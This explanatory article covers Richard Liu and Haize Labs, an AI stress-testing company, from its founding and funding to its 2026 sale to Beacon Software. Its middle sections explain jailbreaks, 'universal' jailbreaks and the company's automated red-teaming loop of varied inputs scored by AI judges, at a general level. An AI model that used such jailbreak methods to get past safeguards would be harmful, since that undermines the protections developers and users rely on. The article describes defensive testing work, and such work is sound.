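# Richard Liu, co-founder of Haize Labs

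## Richard Liu and the founding of Haize Labs

Richard Liu is a co-founder of Haize Labs, a New York company that tests AI systems for failures so their makers can fix them. Liu, a Harvard graduate, started the company with two former classmates: Leonard Tang, who became chief executive, and Steve Li. Beacon Software, a Toronto holding company that buys established software businesses and adds AI to them, acquired Haize Labs in September 2026 on undisclosed terms. Liu shares a name with several unrelated people, including a chemist at Harvard and a co-founder of the financial technology company Huma Finance.

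Haize Labs' customers included Air Canada, Anthropic, Deloitte, Epic Games and OpenAI, as well as family restaurants and immigration law firms, according to Scott (2026) in *Beacon buys New York’s Haize Labs to boost AI reliability*. The company sold software for stress-testing AI systems and then monitoring them in daily use, according to Dina (2026) in *‘No shortage of AI for the Fortune 500’*, and it ran a free programme for small businesses.

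By 2026 Haize Labs had broadened its business. It was hiring people to build AI agents (programs that carry out multi-step tasks) for one industry after another, according to its undated job advertisement *Vertical AI Lead*. *Haize Labs*, a profile on the website of AI Engineer, a conference series for software engineers, also described the company in August 2026 as a builder of agents, with testing as one part of its service. The 2024 reports that name Liu as a founder concern its earlier business of finding faults in other companies' models.

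### Red teaming, jailbreaks and robustness

Red teaming means testing a system by trying to make it fail or misbehave, so that its makers can fix the faults. A person can do this by hand, typing awkward requests into a chatbot and reading the replies, but can't get through many requests in a day. Haize Labs sold automated red teaming, in which software generates the tests and scores the responses.

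A jailbreak is an input that gets an AI model to produce output its safeguards are meant to prevent. Some jailbreaks work on only one model. *White Circle raises $11 million to stop AI models from going rogue* (Nolan, 2026) describes "universal" jailbreaks, single prompts that work on any model.

Both of these terms bear on the broader quality of robustness, which is how well a system keeps behaving as intended when its inputs are varied or hostile. A customer with no bad intent can also push a system into a wrong answer by phrasing a question oddly. AI Engineer's speaker profile *Leonard Tang* gives brittleness as Tang's central concern, meaning that small changes in wording, context or audio can produce very different behaviour, even in an application that has passed its existing tests. If that is right, a fixed list of test questions offers limited assurance, because a correct answer to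 one question is weak evidence that the system will answer a similar one correctly.

### How haizing works

Haizing is Haize Labs' name for its automated stress-testing of AI systems. The company's job advertisement *Software Engineer, Full Stack* explains the word as continuous fuzz-testing. Fuzz-testing comes from ordinary software engineering, where a tester feeds a program many varied inputs and watches for failures. These failures are often obvious because the program crashes, but a language model that gets an answer wrong still returns a fluent sentence, which may be false or break a rule.

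So the tester needs a way to recognise a failure. AI Engineer mentions a second borrowed technique, property-based testing, which provides one. The tester states a property that every answer must have, instead of writing out the right answer to every question. For a bank's assistant, the property might be that every interest rate it quotes appears in the current price list.

With those two pieces in place, haizing runs as a loop. Software produces many variations on the inputs the application will receive, scores each response against that application's own requirements, and uses the scores to direct the next batch of inputs towards areas where failures look likely.

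The last step is there because nobody can try every question. In a blog post of 9 April 2024, Haize Labs called the space of language "combinatorially infinite" and treated red teaming as a search of that space. A search that learns from its own results tries fewer questions that the system handles well.

Much of the difficulty is in the scoring. If the scorer marks good answers as bad, the loop focuses on harmless replies. If it misses a kind of error, the loop moves away from a real fault and the final report is falsely reassuring. Having people check every response would lose most of the speed. Haize Labs worked on this problem. According to AI Engineer, Tang and Nimit Kalra created Verdict, an open-source framework for building more reliable AI judges, in which several models can debate, check their own verdicts or vote.

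To illustrate the loop with invented figures, suppose an airline runs an assistant that answers questions about refunds, and every answer must agree with the airline's written refund rules. In the first round, the software sends the assistant 1,000 varied questions on topics such as delays, cancellations and children's fares. The assistant gets 12 wrong, or 1.2%. Most of the 12 involve tickets that the customer paid for partly with a voucher. In the second round, the software sends 200 new questions similar to those 12, changing the fare, the size of the voucher and the phrasing. The assistant gets 50 wrong, or 25%.

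The error rate rose from 1.2% to 25% because the software moved its questions to where the assistant was already weak, not because the assistant got worse between the two rounds. The increase confirms that the first 12 errors came from a group of related questions that the assistant handles badly, rather than from chance. An engineer now knows to look at the voucher rules.

The 25% doesn't estimate how often customers get a wrong answer, because the software picked those 200 questions for their closeness to known errors. To estimate that, the airline would need to know what share of real questions falls in the bad patch. If the share is 2%, errors of this kind affect 0.02 × 0.25 = 0.005 of all questions, or 0.5%. If it is 0.1%, they affect 0.025%. Pooling the two rounds doesn't help either, because the result, 62 errors in 1,200 questions or about 5.2%, depends on how many questions the software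 happened to ask in each round. Even the original 1.2% describes customers' experience only if the first 1,000 questions resembled what customers ask, in roughly the same proportions, and questions that software has varied on purpose may well not.

The 25% figure is also useful as a baseline for repairs. After changing the assistant, the engineers can ask it the same 200 questions and see whether it makes fewer errors. Adding new questions of the same kind would help, since a change may fix errors on the original 200 but not on similar questions.

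The loop also cannot guarantee that every fault will be found. Haize Labs nevertheless promises, on its company page on the recruitment site Built In, to discover "all their failure modes before production", meaning all the ways in which a customer's models can fail. If none of the airline's first 1,000 questions had touched on vouchers, the second round would have focused on other topics and missed the fault. Testing can find faults and make some kinds less likely, but because the range of inputs is unlimited, a clean result does not rule out undiscovered errors.

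### The founders

The earliest press report to link Liu to the company appeared on the technology news site VentureBeat on 20 June 2024. Best of AI's *Haize Labs is using algorithms to jailbreak leading AI models* (2024), a summary of that report, names the founders as the Harvard graduates Leonard Tang, Richard Liu and Steve Li. Global Village Space's *Haize Labs* adds that the three were classmates. Both summaries draw on VentureBeat's interview with Tang, so they count as one source.

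AI Engineer names the same three founders on a page marked "Company sources" and checked on 28 August 2026. The evidence that Liu is a founder therefore comes largely from the company itself. This is normal for a young private business, and the accounts that list three founders all list the same three.

In an early, undated advertisement, *Research Intern, Fundamental Safety Tooling for LLMs*, Haize Labs wrote that its founding team had worked together "for quite some time" and had turned down Stanford doctoral offers and places at the start-up accelerator Y Combinator. It gave no names. According to AI Engineer, Tang was admitted to Stanford's computer science doctorate and chose the company instead. Nothing similar links Liu to any particular claim in the advertisement.

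The stated reason for starting the company also comes from Tang. According to Global Village Space's account of the VentureBeat interview, Tang said he wanted to work on AI reliability and safety as a research problem that the excitement about AI seemed to have pushed aside. Liu's reason may have been different.

### When the company began

Sources disagree about the founding year. AI Engineer gives 2023, as does Soma Capital's *Haize Labs*, an entry on the investment firm's job board for its portfolio companies. Dina writes that Tang started the company in 2024, and Haize Labs itself referred to its "inception in 2024" in an advertisement for a full-stack engineer. The company's statement doesn't settle the question, because AI Engineer also worked from company sources.

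The earliest post on Haize Labs' blog index, a criticism of the automated services that websites use to moderate content, is dated 10 January 2024. Testing those services and writing up the results would have taken time, so at least some of the work probably began in 2023. In a post dated 24 February 2024, Haize Labs announced that it had released a public leaderboard the week before with Hugging Face, a company that hosts openly available AI models. The leaderboard compared how well different models resist red teaming.

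The internship advertisement also suggests that the company dated its start to around the beginning of 2024. In it, the company offers a place from August to December and says it started six months earlier. The early list of customers makes 2024 the likely year.

Most likely, the founders began working together on the project in late 2023, and the company became a legal entity or their full-time job in early 2024. Registration papers would settle the founding date, but the available evidence only narrows it to 2023 or early 2024.

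Best of AI gives a third date, June 2024, for the company's launch. Haize Labs must have been founded earlier, since the leaderboard came out four months before. In June the company sought wider attention by releasing a video of jailbreaks and offering selected applicants a free trial of its testing software. The software covered text, images, video, voice and code, and Tang told VentureBeat that Anthropic was already a customer.

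This publicity raised the worry that Haize Labs was showing others that safeguards could be broken. According to Global Village Space, Tang answered that the company attacked models in order to supply defences, and that its provocative examples showed why prevention matters. Haize Labs also took requests from outsiders to jailbreak particular models, but said it would use judgement and refuse the most dangerous kinds of content. How well Tang's argument holds depends on who gets the results, since a developer can repair faults reported in private, while a public demonstration informs everyone at once. Selling to developers at least gave the company a commercial reason to report faults privately.

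### Funding

The venture capital firm General Catalyst led Haize Labs' $12.5 million seed round, the first substantial investment in a new company. Simplify's *Haize Labs*, a company profile on a jobs site, dates the round to August 2024. The profile reproduces an article from the trade publication DevCuration, which attributes the amount to Haize Labs' own recruiting materials.

The evidence for the company's valuation is weaker. The Chinese technology outlet 36Kr reported on 11 September 2024 that new funding led by General Catalyst had valued Haize Labs at $100 million, according to a summary on Simplify. The summary also lists $1.05 million in earlier funding from angel investors. According to 36Kr's headline, the company was seven months old when it reached that valuation, which fits a start in early 2024 better than one in 2023.

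WorkOS's *Haize Labs for AI Agent Security* (2025) repeats the $100 million figure and calls it a post-money valuation, which includes the newly invested cash. This adds little support for the figure, because WorkOS sells login software and the article promotes it. The article also says Tang dropped out of a Stanford doctorate, whereas AI Engineer says Tang chose the company after being admitted. DevCuration, writing after the sale in September 2026, found no primary source that gave a verified valuation.

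The $100 million valuation is best treated as a press report, though not an implausible one. If it was the post-money figure for the $12.5 million round, the new investors received 12.5% of the company, leaving 87.5% for the founders, employees and earlier backers. Liu's share is not public.

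## Education, earlier work and signed publications

VentureBeat in June 2024 and 36Kr in September 2024 both reported which university Liu attended, but gave no other details of Liu's education. This account relies on Best of AI for the VentureBeat report and on a Simplify summary for the 36Kr report. 36Kr may have taken the detail from VentureBeat, so the two may not be independent sources. No source found gives Liu's subject or graduation year.

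Tang's studies are better documented than Liu's. According to AI Engineer, Tang studied mathematics and computer science, and Tang's own biography for the technology conference eMerge Americas lists the same subjects. Liu may have studied something else, even though the three founders were classmates.

Liu was probably at Harvard in the early 2020s. The word "classmates" suggests he studied there at about the same time as Tang, whose biography lists nothing between Harvard and Haize Labs, which began in 2023 or early 2024.

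A search for Liu at Harvard turns up a chemist of the same name. Harvard Grid, a university programme that helps researchers start companies, lists a "Prof Richard Liu" beside a project that uses light to separate rare earth elements. He is easily mistaken for the Haize Labs co-founder because the list is of entrepreneurs. A Harvard page about a Richard Liu is useful here only if it also mentions the company or one of its other founders, and no such page has turned up.

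### The founding team's record

The fullest account of what the founders did before Haize Labs is a passage in Haize Labs' *Research Intern*, a copy of the early internship advertisement. Besides the Stanford offers and the places at Y Combinator, it lists four achievements:

- being the first student researcher at Allen AI, a non-profit research institute
- co-leading research and development at a language-technology start-up that had raised a Series A round, usually the first large investment after the seed round
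- writing matchmaking services, guided by machine learning, for more than 50,000 students
- building an educational non-profit that supported 60 countries

Only one person can have been the first student researcher at Allen AI, so at least part of this collective list describes one member rather than the whole group.

Liu was very probably in the founding team the advertisement describes, since it dates from around 2024, when the press named Liu as a founder. The company was still advertising a research internship on Built In in May 2026, but reusing the old text would not change whom it originally described.

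Liu may well have done at least one of the four things, though nobody can say which. Suppose, for illustration, that each was the work of one of the three founders, with each founder equally likely. The chance that Liu did none of them is then (2/3)⁴ = 16/81, or about 20%, which leaves about an 80% chance that Liu did at least one.

If the founding team had five members, those figures would fall to 1 in 5 and about 59%. They could be even lower if one person did most of the things on the list. Under any of these assumptions, a biography that said Liu held the Allen AI post would probably be wrong.

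The Stanford offers are the only item in the advertisement that a named person's profile supports, and the profile is Tang's. The plural in "our Stanford PhD offers" suggests that at least one other member had an offer too, but a company that writes as "we" may use a plural for a single offer. A second offer could also have gone to Li or to an early colleague who was not a founder, so the chance that Liu had one is probably less than even, although he is one of only two other founders.

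The claim about Y Combinator is even harder to attribute to one person, because accelerators usually admit companies and their founders together. It could refer to all three founders, or to an earlier project that one of them ran with other people. The advertisement also says the team got into accelerators several times "(and turned down multiple times)", which could mean that the team declined places or that accelerators rejected it.

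DevCuration's article on Simplify names one programme that Haize Labs joined, the fourth batch of AI Grant, which backs AI start-ups. This is part of the company's history and doesn't show what Liu did before.

Harvard Gazette's *Matchmaker, matchmaker put me in your algorithm* (2020) describes Datamatch, a well-known matchmaking service run by Harvard students. It paired students for dates and gave them free food at local restaurants, and by 2020 it was expanding to two dozen colleges. One of the two students in charge had the surname Liu. A reader who knew that the founders of Haize Labs went to Harvard could easily mistake Datamatch for the matchmaking service in the advertisement and wrongly conclude that Richard Liu ran it.

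But the student was Teddy Liu, a different person. The article mentions none of the founders of Haize Labs, and the advertisement doesn't name Datamatch. One of the founders may still have worked on Datamatch, since its size would fit the figure of 50,000 students, but there is no evidence that Richard Liu did.

A second source could settle any of these items. It could be an announcement from Allen AI about its first student researcher or a list of the non-profit's founders, but it would have to connect the person to Haize Labs. Otherwise, a matching name would present the same difficulty as the Harvard professor.

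### The leaderboard article

The closest thing to a signed publication by Liu is an article on Hugging Face, *Introducing the Red-Teaming Resistance Leaderboard*. The Hugging Face profiles *Richard* (username richard2) and *Steve Li* both list it with the date 23 February. They omit the year, but Haize Labs' blog post about the leaderboard is from 24 February 2024. Hugging Face records likes and upvotes separately from articles, so the listing most likely means that the owner of the richard2 account co-wrote the article rather than just upvoted it.

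The case for identifying this Richard as Liu is circumstantial. Haize Labs released the leaderboard, one of its co-founders appears as an author, and another is called Richard. All the activity the account shows is also connected with the leaderboard. It lists one article and one like, which is for the leaderboard itself, and it follows nobody. This is consistent with someone opening the account to sign the article and then hardly using it again.

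The timing fits too. The Richard account liked the leaderboard three months before the date of its profile, when the leaderboard had 29 likes. Li's account liked it five months before the date of its profile, when the total was 31. The higher total suggests that Li's profile is later, so both accounts may have liked the leaderboard at around the same time. Friends and colleagues often do that when they release something, but other contributors do too.

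The main weakness is that the account shows no surname. Hugging Face also worked on the leaderboard, so the author could be a Richard who worked there, or an early colleague at Haize Labs. The profile also lists the account's organisations as "None yet", whereas Tang's Hugging Face profile lists Haize Labs. This matters less, because people can use the site without joining their employer's group, and Tang's profile may date from a later period.

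The account is probably Liu's. Haize Labs had only ten employees even on its later Built In profile, so a second Richard on its side of the project would be surprising. The number of people who contributed from Hugging Face is harder to judge. A profile with a surname, or a remark by Li or Tang about who wrote the article, would remove most of the doubt.

Haize Labs wrote on its blog that it wanted a new leaderboard because it thought many of the attacks in the large body of recent research on automated red teaming were "extremely contrived" and unlikely to cause trouble in real use. It also said that simple, lightweight classifiers could stop most of them. A classifier is a program that sorts text into categories such as harmful or harmless, so a developer can place one in front of a model as a filter.

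This affects how to read a ranking of models. Suppose one model produces harmful output when given strange strings of text that no customer would type and a simple filter would catch. Another model resists all of these strings but complies with a plainly worded harmful request. A test made up of such strings would rank the second model higher, although the first might pose little risk to the people using it. A test built from realistic attacks should produce a ranking closer to how the two models behave in use, if its designers have judged correctly which attacks are realistic.

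If Liu co-wrote the Hugging Face article, Liu was working on how to measure robustness by February 2024, four months before the earliest press report that names Liu. It would still be unclear whether Liu chose the attacks, wrote the code, ran the tests or drafted the text. The separate blog post has no named author, so its criticism of earlier attacks can be attributed to the company but not to Liu.

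### Papers, talks and interviews

The blog's index lists ten posts, dated from 10 January to 9 December 2024, without an author's name for any of them. Liu may have written several of them or none, since the posts use "we" and being a founder does not establish that Liu wrote any particular one.

The company's signed research, such as Verdict, lists only other people as authors. Tang is the only conference speaker from Haize Labs listed by AI Engineer. Searches of the web, research preprints and news found no paper, talk or interview by Liu. The searches were not exhaustive, and a paper or talk is easy to miss because the name is so common.

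The reference list of *A Two-Model Approach for Humour Style Recognition* (2024) includes *The Naughtyformer* (2022), a paper about a language model that understands offensive humour, by Leonard Tang, Alexander Cai, Steve Li and Jason Wang. This Steve Li is probably the co-founder, though that name is common too. If so, the other two founders, Tang and Li, were doing research together at least a year before Haize Labs began, which supports the advertisement's claim of a long collaboration. Liu is not an author, so the paper doesn't show when Liu joined them.

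Tang's route into the field is fairly clear, since AI Engineer lists adversarial robustness (resistance to hostile inputs) among Tang's research subjects at Harvard. Li's route is less clear, but work on offensive humour is related to content moderation, the subject of the company's first blog post.

There is no comparable record of how Liu learned about robustness. Liu may have studied it at Harvard, encountered it in a job, or learned it while building the company with two friends who already knew the subject. If the account is Liu's, the leaderboard article is the earliest sign of Liu's work in the field. Otherwise, the earliest sign is the June 2024 press coverage.

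## Liu's role at Haize Labs and the sale to Beacon

In the sources found, Liu's only title is "co-founder". AI Engineer's profiles of Haize Labs and Tang both name Liu as a founder, but neither connects Liu with a department, product or piece of research.

That leaves Liu's daily work unknown, because "co-founder" only means that he helped start the company, and people keep the title after they leave. In September 2026, DevCuration described the company's team page and gave Li's title only as co-founder too, so Haize Labs may never have given job titles to any founder except its chief executive. Co-founders who aren't chief executive often run engineering, but calling Liu the chief technology officer would be a guess.

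### Who spoke for the company

Tang did most of the public speaking, including the June 2024 VentureBeat interview. Tang's eMerge Americas speaker page lists a private round table on AI and a stage session on securing and governing autonomous systems in legal work.

In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers. Haize Labs was one of the outside organisations that had tested it before release. Tang and two employees who were not founders, Aidan Ewart and Brian Huang, appeared on *Red Teaming o1 Part 1/2*, an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution about those tests.

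Liu's absence from the episode means little, because the host, Nathan Labenz, wanted people who had tested o1 and arranged the interviews within hours. His choice of guests depended on who had done that work and who was free. Li wasn't there either. On this evidence, Liu and Li looked much alike in 2024, since both were founders with no stated job and neither took part in the interviews. The coverage of the company's sale two years later treats them differently.

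### The sale

Beacon Software announced on 17 September 2026 that it had bought Haize Labs. Neither company disclosed the price. According to DevCuration, they gave no separate closing date, so the deal may have closed on a different day from the announcement.

Nilam Ganenthiran, a former president of the grocery delivery company Instacart, founded Beacon in January 2024. It buys software companies that serve a single trade or a small market. Beacon's engineers and AI staff then improve the products, and it tries to raise profits by centralizing accounting, personnel and other office work, according to The Logic's *Beacon Software raises US$225M to keep buying and AI-ing small tech firms*. In June 2026 Beacon owned just over 30 companies and was buying about one a week. By the time it bought Haize Labs, it owned 45.

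Those 45 companies had more than 22,000 business and institutional customers, Dina reported, or about 490 each on average. A later example of the type of company Beacon buys is Ganaz, a Seattle company that makes payroll and personnel software for farm employers. Stiffler (2026) reported in *Seattle farmworker payroll startup Ganaz acquired as CEO Hannah Freeman steps away* that Beacon bought it in October 2026.

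Haize Labs was an unusual purchase for Beacon because it was a young research company rather than an established supplier to one trade. Scott reported that Beacon was attracted partly by Haize Labs' work with small businesses, and that the deal brought in engineers Beacon needed. DevCuration, citing the magazine Fast Company, wrote that Tang had already worked with TrueBallot, a Beacon company that runs elections, on moving its systems to the cloud and on counting ballots.

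Haize Labs and Beacon also shared an investor, General Catalyst. It led Haize Labs' seed round, and one of its managing directors praised Beacon in Beacon's June 2026 funding announcement. General Catalyst may have introduced the two companies or encouraged the sale, though none of the sources found reports that it did.

Beacon can afford research that takes time to produce a return. It raised $225 million in June 2026 in what it called its Series C round. The Canada Pension Plan's investment board later put in $50 million, which helped bring the round to $425 million, according to Nichols (2026) in *CPPIB takes $50-million USD stake in AI holding firm Beacon Software*.

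### What the research group is to build

The Haize Labs team became Beacon's Applied AI Research Group, which Tang leads as vice president of AI research. Tang is also to lead work on what Beacon calls its AI operating system, a set of AI tools that it installs across the companies it owns. Dina reported that Li was also moving to Beacon, but gave no title.

The group is meant to build AI infrastructure that many of these companies can reuse. According to DevCuration, it will also use each company's specialist knowledge to create tests of what a good answer looks like, and will red-team and monitor the AI systems before and after release. Haize Labs already did much of this work for outside customers. Beacon has not published a plan for those customers, so it is unclear whether the group will keep serving them.

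However, the 45 companies don't share a definition of failure. DevCuration gave the example of a campground booking system and a union election system. The same software could run the haizing loop for both, but each system needs its own rules that every answer must satisfy. For instance, a booking assistant must never offer a pitch that someone else has reserved, and an election system must never count two ballots from one voter. People who know each business have to supply those rules.

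A single pass mark for all the companies would therefore be misleading. Suppose both systems handle 99% of cases correctly. The campground's system would make one poor suggestion in every 100, which staff could correct when the guest complained. In an election with 1,000 voters, ten ballots would be mishandled, which could change a close result, and the voters might never find out. DevCuration also warned that a generic score may hide the exception a customer cares about.

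### What the sale may have meant for Liu

Liu may have made money from the sale even if Liu no longer worked at Haize Labs. Founders of venture-backed companies commonly earn their shares over four years and keep what they have earned if they leave early. If Haize Labs used that arrangement from January 2024, a founder who left in January 2026 would have kept half their shares.

The value of those shares is unknown. Beacon and Haize Labs have not disclosed who owned the company at the time of the sale, or whether Beacon paid in cash or in its own stock. The reported $100 million valuation of 2024 is a weak guide to the sale price, because a company can sell for far more or less than investors once thought it was worth. Investors also often have the right to recover their money before founders receive anything, so Liu's shares could have brought in very little if the price was low.

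### Liu's absence in September 2026

DevCuration's article of 18 September 2026, the day after the announcement, did not mention Liu. Its description of the Haize Labs team page named Tang as co-founder and chief executive and Li as co-founder, alongside a technical team and advisers. Dina's report of the same day also named Tang and Li but not Liu.

Three weeks earlier, on 28 August, AI Engineer had checked its profile of Haize Labs, which still names all three founders. This doesn't contradict DevCuration, because AI Engineer was describing who started the company, whereas a team page normally shows who works there now. Both descriptions could be correct if, for example, Liu had left in 2025.

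The two dates do not establish that Liu left between 28 August and 18 September. AI Engineer's sentence about the founding would have been just as true on 28 August if he had left two years earlier.

The 2024 press reports have the same weakness, since they too name Liu only as a founder. But they date from the company's first year, when a founder was probably still working there. If Liu did leave, it could have been at almost any time in the two years between September 2024 and the sale, or even earlier.

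Other explanations are possible. DevCuration's summary of the team page may have left out a name. Liu may have asked not to appear on the page, or may have kept a board seat without working at the company. Haize Labs may also have changed the page for the sale to show the people moving to Beacon, in which case Liu may have stayed until the deal and then chosen not to join the new owner. Liu could also be among the technical staff without the co-founder title, though this is unlikely because the page gives Li that title.

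As a rough calculation, suppose that before seeing any report of the team page, a reader thought there was a 30% chance that Liu had left, and that DevCuration would fail to name Liu 95% of the time if Liu had left but only 5% of the time if Liu was still there. DevCuration's omission of Liu then raises the chance that Liu had left from 30% to 0.285 / (0.285 + 0.035), or about 89%.

If DevCuration's summary was loose enough to omit a serving co-founder 30% of the time, the probability of a departure is 0.285 / (0.285 + 0.21), or about 58%. All of these inputs are guesses. They make a departure look more likely than not, but the strength of that conclusion depends on how carefully DevCuration, a single trade publication, described one web page.

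Dina's report adds some support, because Liu is missing from two different kinds of record: a list of staff and an account of who is moving to a new owner. But Dina and DevCuration both relied largely on what the two companies had published, so they are not fully independent. Beacon (2026) stated in the German version of its announcement that the leadership of Haize Labs would run the new group, but that doesn't settle whether Liu was part of the leadership by then.

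The lack of any report that Liu had left doesn't show that Liu stayed. When Beacon bought Ganaz, Stiffler reported that Ganaz co-founder Hannah Freeman was stepping away, but Freeman was also the company's chief executive, so the departure was part of the news. A co-founder with no public role could leave Haize Labs without any reporter noticing, especially long before the sale.

None of the sources found gives a reason for any departure by Liu either, and nothing in them favours one explanation over another.

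Dated copies of the team page would help most. If Liu appeared on a copy from March 2025 but not on one from September 2025, he would have been removed from the page between those dates, although companies can be slow to update such pages. Searches, which were not exhaustive, found no dated copy and no later job held by a Richard Liu whom a source connects with Haize Labs.

A connection to Haize Labs matters because Richard Liu is a common name. A new employer's biography that mentioned Haize Labs would identify the right person, as would a statement from Tang or Li about where Liu went.
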